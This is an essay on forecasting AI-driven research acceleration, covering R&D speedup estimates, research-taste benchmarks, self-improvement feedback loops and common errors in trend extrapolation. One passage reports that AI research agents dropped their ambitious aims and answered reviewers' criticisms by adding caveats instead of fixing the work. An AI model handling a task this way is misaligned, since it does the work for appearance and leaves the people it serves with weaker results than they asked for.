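Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also found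 it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

These figures must be converted before they can be compared with those in AI 2027, because the scenario's multipliers cover only algorithms. Suppose better algorithms used to account for half of all progress and more computing power for the other half. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has raised overall progress to 1.8 times the old rate, which requires a multiplier of 2.6 for algorithms. The scenario has a multiplier of 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.6 fits Zvi's judgement that events are several months ahead of AI 2027. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 converts to multipliers between 1.5 and 4.2, which covers every stage of the scenario from early 2026 to March 2027.

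### Can AI models choose the experiments?

If AI only writes code and runs experiments, people's decisions about which experiments to run will eventually limit the pace of research. TasteVal measures part of an AI model's skill at making these decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and split the work between two models. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one AI chip.

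Twenty-four experts, many from leading laboratories, worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it could match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary so much between problems.

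Across 20 models, the score doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and every three months after that. If AI research depends heavily on experiments, this kind of change would let a fixed stock of chips produce faster progress.

The quality of the final answers in the same runs has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break in the trend. Recent models reach a good answer much faster than earlier ones, but there has been no matching acceleration in how far they improve on it. Whether an extrapolation shows an accelerating technology or an ordinary exponential therefore depends on which of these two measures it uses.

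Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts' submissions contained no such component either, so this result does little to distinguish models from people. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did the better model runs.

The problems give models a reliable score after every attempt, an advantage that real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of two Claude models fell to 49% and 40% of its previous level. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant, but both are large enough to matter. TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose which problem to work on.

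*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) tested that less structured kind of work with "shadow evaluations". An agent received the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers, without access to the findings. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and chips for experiments.

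The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither changed its approach much afterwards. They received automated reviews listing many of the problems that the experts later found, and responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their money unspent.

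Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the experts. So it nearly matched them on problems with a clear score but failed badly when it had to judge for itself whether the work was good.

The shadow evaluations have weaknesses too. They covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Both reviewers R&D World quotes were also co-authors of the study. In the accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team acknowledges that two of its leaders are known for doubting explosive AI progress, and says it recruited collaborators who don't all share that view. The agents' failure to spend their budgets or follow instructions might also be fairly easy to train away, but poor judgement about a research direction might not be.

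### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In a 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the loop is real but far too weak for an explosion. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a strength of 1 means that each improvement leads to another of equal size, his estimate puts the loop between 0.1 and 0.2. The later improvements then shrink, like the gains in Walsh's example, and together add only 25% to the first improvement at a strength of 0.2, or 11% at 0.1.

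His main evidence that AI research is harder than tests suggest comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. From January to July 2026, OpenAI's models, working without human help, could complete tasks that take a person about 15 minutes 80% of the time. AI 2027 had forecast 11 hours for July, 44 times as long. METR's test of Mythos Preview gave about three hours, and a rule of thumb based on the ECI suggests 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

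AI 2027 therefore looks roughly on schedule by one measure and far behind by the other. METR's tasks are the fairer test because the forecast was about tasks like those. OpenAI's records are closer to the work a feedback loop would involve, since a model building its successor will also face messy tasks. But a person may step in for many reasons, including a vague instruction, and a model that needs a minute of help every 15 minutes could still greatly speed up research. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI takes part in or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

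Another estimate puts the shortfall much lower. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whose work Jaffe and Sherburn summarise, calculated how much each additional ECI point must add to research effort for progress in algorithms to sustain itself. They put the threshold at 15.4% per point and the actual effect at about 9%, so the effect would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. Their calculation leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add TasteVal's trend, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AI runs the whole laboratory, but only in some cases if a third of the research budget still goes to people.

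Such results also depend on the scales chosen for the axes, as with chess ratings. About five ECI points correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. If a loop adds an hour to that length every generation without end, progress looks steady on a chart of hours but appears to slow on a chart of ECI points, because each doubling takes more generations than the last. Whether a loop "sustains itself" therefore depends on which scale is used to judge if the gain per generation stays constant.

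In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects losses in every round of self-improvement. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and nothing to be lost along the way. He thinks friction will prevent all three. An agent can lower a single error score by running many experiments, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In the later stages of training, he thinks more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, where a gain on one task can easily make the model worse at others. Adding agents and chips also produces more repetition.

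From this Lambert predicts that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. On the index METR used, the line has instead become about twice as steep since October 2025. One change in slope within a year doesn't refute a longer-run prediction, and he did expect a year or more of rapid progress. But if losses were already growing as fast as AI's contribution, the line should not have become steeper.

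METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data over the next 12 months. Generation-by-generation extrapolation requires this kind of search for obstacles that could stop progress, and METR had unusually good access. But the search looked only 12 months ahead, and METR has little confidence in the result because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck in code review. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so an automated reviewer checks every change.

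### Is the time between models getting shorter?

None of these measurements gives the generation time, which determines whether a feedback loop can lead to a finite-time singularity. Release dates are the easiest substitute. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, intervals of 33 and 29 months. GPT-6 Astra was out by October 2026, at most 14 months later. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had followed it with Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5 by October 2026, about one release every two months.

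The trend is less clear than it looks, because companies choose which models get a new number. Some releases are trained from scratch, and others are existing models with further training. The size of the step also varies. Anthropic reports the length of software task that three models, about a year apart, could each complete half the time: four minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The first step is about 22-fold and the second eightfold. Both are faster than the old trend of one doubling every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold a year according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, but the second step is smaller than the first.

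The dates when Anthropic finished training its unreleased models are better evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, under the codenames that METR received. Anthropic finished one every month or two: Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

Even these dates don't show how long the loop takes, because a company can work on several models at once. Suppose each model takes six months to build and the company starts a new one every six weeks. A model is then finished every six weeks, but it can help from the start only with models begun after it is finished, so the loop still takes six months. Starting models more often would shorten the interval between them without shortening the loop.

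Measuring the loop requires knowing how long design, training and testing take for each model, and little of this is public. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after further training and tests. A company's own staff can start using a model before its release, so release dates matter less for the loop. Anthropic's researchers were judging the effect of Mythos Preview on their work in March 2026, the month before its release. METR had data on several stages of development and studied what might delay them, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the published version.

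New models are appearing more often, and the measured rate of improvement at Anthropic has about doubled. Public evidence doesn't show whether the loop has become shorter or whether each pass brings a larger gain.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters who look at the same evidence give dates more than a decade apart, partly because they are predicting different events. An AI that leads research inside one company is a much smaller step than one that can do every job.

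| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's internal data | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning | March 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, with TasteVal's trend | Superintelligence (median) | Late 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
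| AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's assumptions | Superintelligence (median) | Mid-2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of work (median) | 2040 |

Several of these dates have moved recently. Earlier in 2026, Patel, a podcaster, put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In November he announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. A major reason was the speed of AI's advances in mathematics. Todd doubted in early 2026 that a feedback loop was causing the faster progress. By November he considered it plausible that AI research at Anthropic would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

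A forecast can depend heavily on one short trend. The AI Futures Model's forecast moved from mid-2030 to late 2028 when Jaffe and Sherburn changed a single input, the rate at which models get better at choosing experiments. The chance that this skill alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. The new input comes from less than a year of data on eight problems. The result also depends on the trend continuing and on models improving just as quickly at choosing good problems. Jaffe and Sherburn call it a naive extrapolation.

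The medians also make the forecasters look further apart than they are. Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation only in 2040, said in a November debate that there was about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. With Kokotajlo's assumptions, the AI Futures Model gives a 46% chance of superintelligence before 2030.

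## Which mistakes are common in informal extrapolation?

Some common mistakes make a long run of generations look more likely than it is. Others make forecasters expect a stop too soon.

### Treating a chain of plausible steps as probable

A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. For example, if six independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is only 26%. People miss this because they judge a story by how well its parts fit together, and an extra detail can improve the fit.

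In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how strong this tendency is. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Almost nobody made it when the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman.

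In case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The error rate fell to 56% when people had to bet on one of the statements, and to 36% when graduate students who had taken several statistics courses used the rating scale. Physicians made the same error 91% of the time when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

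The experiment closest to technology forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The invasion was a possible cause that the first group may not have thought of. The gap between the estimates was smaller when the cause was obvious. Forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

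Tversky and Kahneman designed these questions to provoke the error, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in ordinary forecasting. But most readers of a scenario are in the second group's position, because they see only the detailed version.

The 26% figure can also be too low, because steps often have causes in common. Suppose a field has a 75% chance of being well funded, and each step has a 95% chance of success with good funding and a 35% chance without it. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of completing all six is now 55%. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If engineers have two independent ways of taking each step, each with an 80% chance of working, the chance of completing all six is 78%. Without alternative routes, the whole chain cannot be more probable than its least likely step.

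The remedy is to estimate the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent. Counting cases also helps. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's surveys, 65% of students thought that the percentage of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack was higher than the percentage who had had a heart attack. Only 11% made this error when students were asked about 100 men and first estimated how many were over 55. A forecaster can imagine 100 futures, estimate how many include the first step, and then estimate how many of those include the second.

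### Following one technology when the outcome depends on several

In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed several years early, but the AI didn't follow. Human-level AI also depended on better algorithms and how much computing power they would need, and he had no trend line for either.

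The biologists Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, object to any forecast of a Singularity based on computer speed alone. They argue that investment moves to whatever is holding back growth, so once computing is cheap and plentiful, something else becomes the bottleneck and faster computers matter less. They therefore prefer measures that don't depend on one technology. The number of scientific publications doubled about every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents doubles about every 25. By comparison, the fastest-moving technologies double in about a year. Sharov and Gordon conclude that the complexity of civilisation doubles roughly every 20 years, and they see no sign of a Singularity.

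Their objection is sound, but their alternative is weak, because counts of papers and patents can grow faster or slower than what people are able to do. They also wrote that computing was no longer the key factor in most applications, and that further progress in it would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. Since then, AI has made computing power scarce again, which shows that a technology can become a bottleneck again after it stops being one.

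Sharov and Gordon themselves rely on a single trend in the main part of their paper. They find that the length of functional DNA in the most complex organisms has doubled about every 376 million years. Extending this trend back to a single pair of DNA letters, they date the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They conclude that life came from elsewhere, but a simpler explanation is that functional DNA lengthened faster at first.

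A forecaster can avoid this mistake by listing everything the outcome requires and extrapolating the slowest item as well as the fastest.

### Confusing a measure with what it stands for

Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers reduce the failure rate by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
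| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | no finite value |

The percentage of correct answers rises in a straight line, while the number of tasks per failure has a finite-time singularity in year five. A forecaster who plotted only tasks per failure would think that progress was exploding.

Ord uses the time between failures as an example of what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates and that the one at the centre did not.

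Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model with an infinite time horizon would do tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were, but it might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or having original ideas. He also doubts that such a rise would make generations much shorter, because the time horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

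Before extending a trend, it helps to ask what the highest possible value would mean in practice and to plot a second measure of the same ability. If only one curve accelerates, the acceleration may come from the measurement scale.

### Making later steps too vague to be wrong

A forecaster who extrapolates computer chips might begin by describing a particular transistor and the machines that would make it. By the third generation the description might have shrunk to "new materials", and by the sixth to "a new kind of computing", which is too vague for any event to contradict.

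Vague forecasts are tempting because they are more likely to come true. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an inflation forecast of 3% to 12% is safer than one of 6% to 9%, but less useful. They write that a hypothesis "must risk refutation to be valuable", though it also loses value if it is almost certain to be wrong.

A forecast should be exact about the amount and the date but leave the method open where it is unknown, because every added detail makes it less probable, as with long chains. "Chips will do ten times as many calculations per joule by 2035" can turn out to be false even though it doesn't mention how anyone will build them. Stine did the opposite when he inferred from his speed curve that some scientific breakthrough must be coming.

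For each step, the forecaster should name a dated observation that would show the step to be wrong. The chain should end at the first step for which they can't name one, though the technology may continue to develop past that point.

### Leaving out cost, demand, regulation and experiments

People often ask whether engineers could build something but forget to ask whether anyone would pay for it or be allowed to use it. Human travel stopped getting faster because of money and motive, not physics. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, makes a similar point about the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. He thinks that the existing type of engine had reached its limit, and that there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15, an American rocket-powered research plane,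 had flown twice as fast in 1967.

Forecasters tend to dismiss such obstacles because each one is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people think in scenarios, they tend to judge an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. This bias favours the success of a careful plan over its failure. If a step faces ten independent obstacles, each with a 5% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

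Physical experiments add delays that faster thinking can't remove. If a regulator wants to know whether a drug still works after five years, the trial takes five years, no matter how quickly a computer designed the drug.

For each step, the forecaster should write down who would buy the product and at what price, who has to approve it, and how long the longest test takes.

### Taking the end of one design for the end of the function

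The opposite mistake is to find a real limit and apply it too widely. An ordinary incandescent bulb produces about 15 lumens per watt, because most of the energy becomes heat. A hotter filament gives more light per watt but evaporates sooner. Someone who studied filaments in 1930 could have worked this out and still wrongly concluded that electric lighting would never become much more efficient. Fluorescent tubes reach about 100 lumens per watt, and the best LEDs more than 200.

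The remedy is to look for two limits, one for the current design and one for anything that does the same job. For good-quality white light, the second limit is somewhere above 300 lumens per watt, so today's best LEDs can't become even twice as efficient. The limit on filaments applied to only one design, so in 1930 it was a poor guide to how far electric lighting could improve.

A gap between the two limits doesn't guarantee that a better design will arrive. The inflation-adjusted price of nails in the United States fell by about 90% between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, as new ways of making them replaced older ones. The price then stopped falling, and no new process has made nails much cheaper since.

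### Announcing a slowdown too early

People often respond to a chart of AI progress by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander agrees, but points out that this doesn't tell anyone when the curve will bend. He gives three examples of forecasters who expected it too soon:

- The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, and they kept falling.
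- The International Energy Agency's yearly outlook repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it continued.
- In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's data on AI models and predicted a slowdown. The next model to come out didn't fit the prediction.

Alexander chose these examples as the worst cases he knew, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Growth in travel speed and accelerator energy did slow, and people who expected those trends to continue were wrong. Still, his examples show that a forecast of a slowdown needs a mechanism and a date as much as a forecast of growth does.

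He thinks the best way to predict the bend is to understand what drives the trend. In an epidemic, for example, a forecaster can work from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will, on average, last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the usual version, if a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is:

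*T*/(*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the current period of AI scaling from 2019, so it had lasted seven years when he wrote. The formula gives a 50% chance that it will last at least seven more years and a 22% chance that it will end within two.

This is a weak prediction, since the same formula gives a 90% range of about four months to 133 years. The formula also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, but people often notice a trend only after it has grown large, when it may be closer to its end. Actual knowledge should override the formula. For example, we know that a 100-year-old will not live another 100 years. Lindy's law is still useful as a default, because anyone who expects an earlier end, or a much later one, then has to give a reason.

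### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published an experiment in which students saw a pollution index rise over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, then intuitively predicted its value five years later. The index was growing by a factor of about 2.72 a year, so at that rate it would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants guessed less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

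Wagenaar and Timmers describe the pattern in these guesses in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People did multiply by the same factor each year, but the factor was far too small, because they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. With exactly a fifth, the index grows by 22% a year and reaches only about 400. Showing people more of the series didn't help. Someone who imagined technology this way would expect ten doublings to bring a fourfold improvement instead of a 1,024-fold one.

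Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the 1975 experiment flawed but influential. Wagenaar and Sagaria tested several series but published the details of only one, so later researchers kept using the same example. But the finding that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't depend on that experiment. In Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), participants were told how fast a disease was spreading, so only one answer was correct. At 26% a day, about a thousand cases become a million in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000, and 90% of participants guessed too low.

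When Schonger and Sele instead told people that cases doubled every three days, almost the same rate, the median guess rose to 256,000 and the share who underestimated fell to 67%. They also asked how many cases people could prevent by slowing the spread from 26% a day to 9%. The correct answer is about 986,000, but the median guess was 8,600. People who underestimate exponential growth thus also underestimate the effect of slowing it, and can therefore dismiss a small change in generation time that would matter greatly after ten generations.

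Presenting the numbers differently can also reduce the error. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people did better when the same process was shown as a falling series. For computing, this would mean showing the cost of a calculation instead of the number of calculations per dollar. In Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene's *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), 521 people extended trends on charts. Participants were accurate with straight lines but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale reduced the error, but the most reliable remedy is to calculate the answer.

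### A written form for each step

Most of these mistakes are easier to notice if the forecaster writes down, for each step, the measure, the mechanism, the generation time, the cost, the bottleneck, the known limit, the probability and the observation that would show the forecast is wrong. The form below covers one step in the energy density of electric-car batteries, which is the energy a cell stores per kilogram.

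The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and good cells in mass-produced cars now store about 280. In each cell, lithium moves between two electrodes. One is usually graphite, which makes up about a fifth of the cell's weight and serves only to hold the lithium while the cell is charged. If the lithium could collect there as a thin layer of metal instead, engineers could leave out the graphite. The cell would store the same energy with a fifth less weight, or about 350 watt-hours per kilogram.

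| Entry | The next step for electric-car batteries |
|---|---|
| Measure | Watt-hours per kilogram of cell, in cars that sell at least 100,000 a year: from 280 to 350 |
| Mechanism | A thin layer of lithium metal replaces the graphite |
| Generation time | About six years, if density keeps rising at its average rate since 1991, which is 3.7% a year |
| Cost | At most 20% more than today's cells for the same energy |
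| Bottleneck | Tests of how long the cells last |
| Known limit | About 760 with the same second electrode, even if everything else weighed nothing; about 2,600 for lithium and sulphur |
| Probability | 50% |
| Observation that would refute it | By the end of 2032, no manufacturer has sold 100,000 cars in a year with cells of at least 350 |

The measure specifies mass-produced cars because companies have already made small numbers of cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram. The cost entry matters because many car makers have switched to heavier, cheaper cells and could keep choosing them even if the lighter cell worked perfectly.

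Testing is the bottleneck because a car battery has to survive about 1,000 cycles of charging and discharging. If each cycle takes six hours, one test takes 250 days. A cell that has no spare lithium and must keep 80% of its capacity can lose only about 0.02% of its lithium per cycle, so a small flaw may appear only late in the test. Five consecutive rounds of redesign and testing would take almost three and a half years, more than half of the generation. AI could suggest better designs for each round, but charging the cells faster to shorten the test would change how they age.

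The probability combines several rough guesses. Suppose there is a 70% chance that lithium-metal cells pass the tests in time, a 60% chance that they are cheap enough if they pass, and a 70% chance that a large manufacturer adopts them if they are. Multiplying these gives 29%. Silicon is another route, because it holds far more lithium than the same weight of graphite. If it has a 30% chance of reaching the target when lithium metal fails, the total rises to about 50%. Someone who disagrees with the total can say which of the four guesses they would change.

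The known limit allows three more gains of 25% after this one without changing the second electrode. But engineers can leave out the graphite only once, so anyone who fills in the form for the step from 350 to about 440 will have to find another way to save weight.
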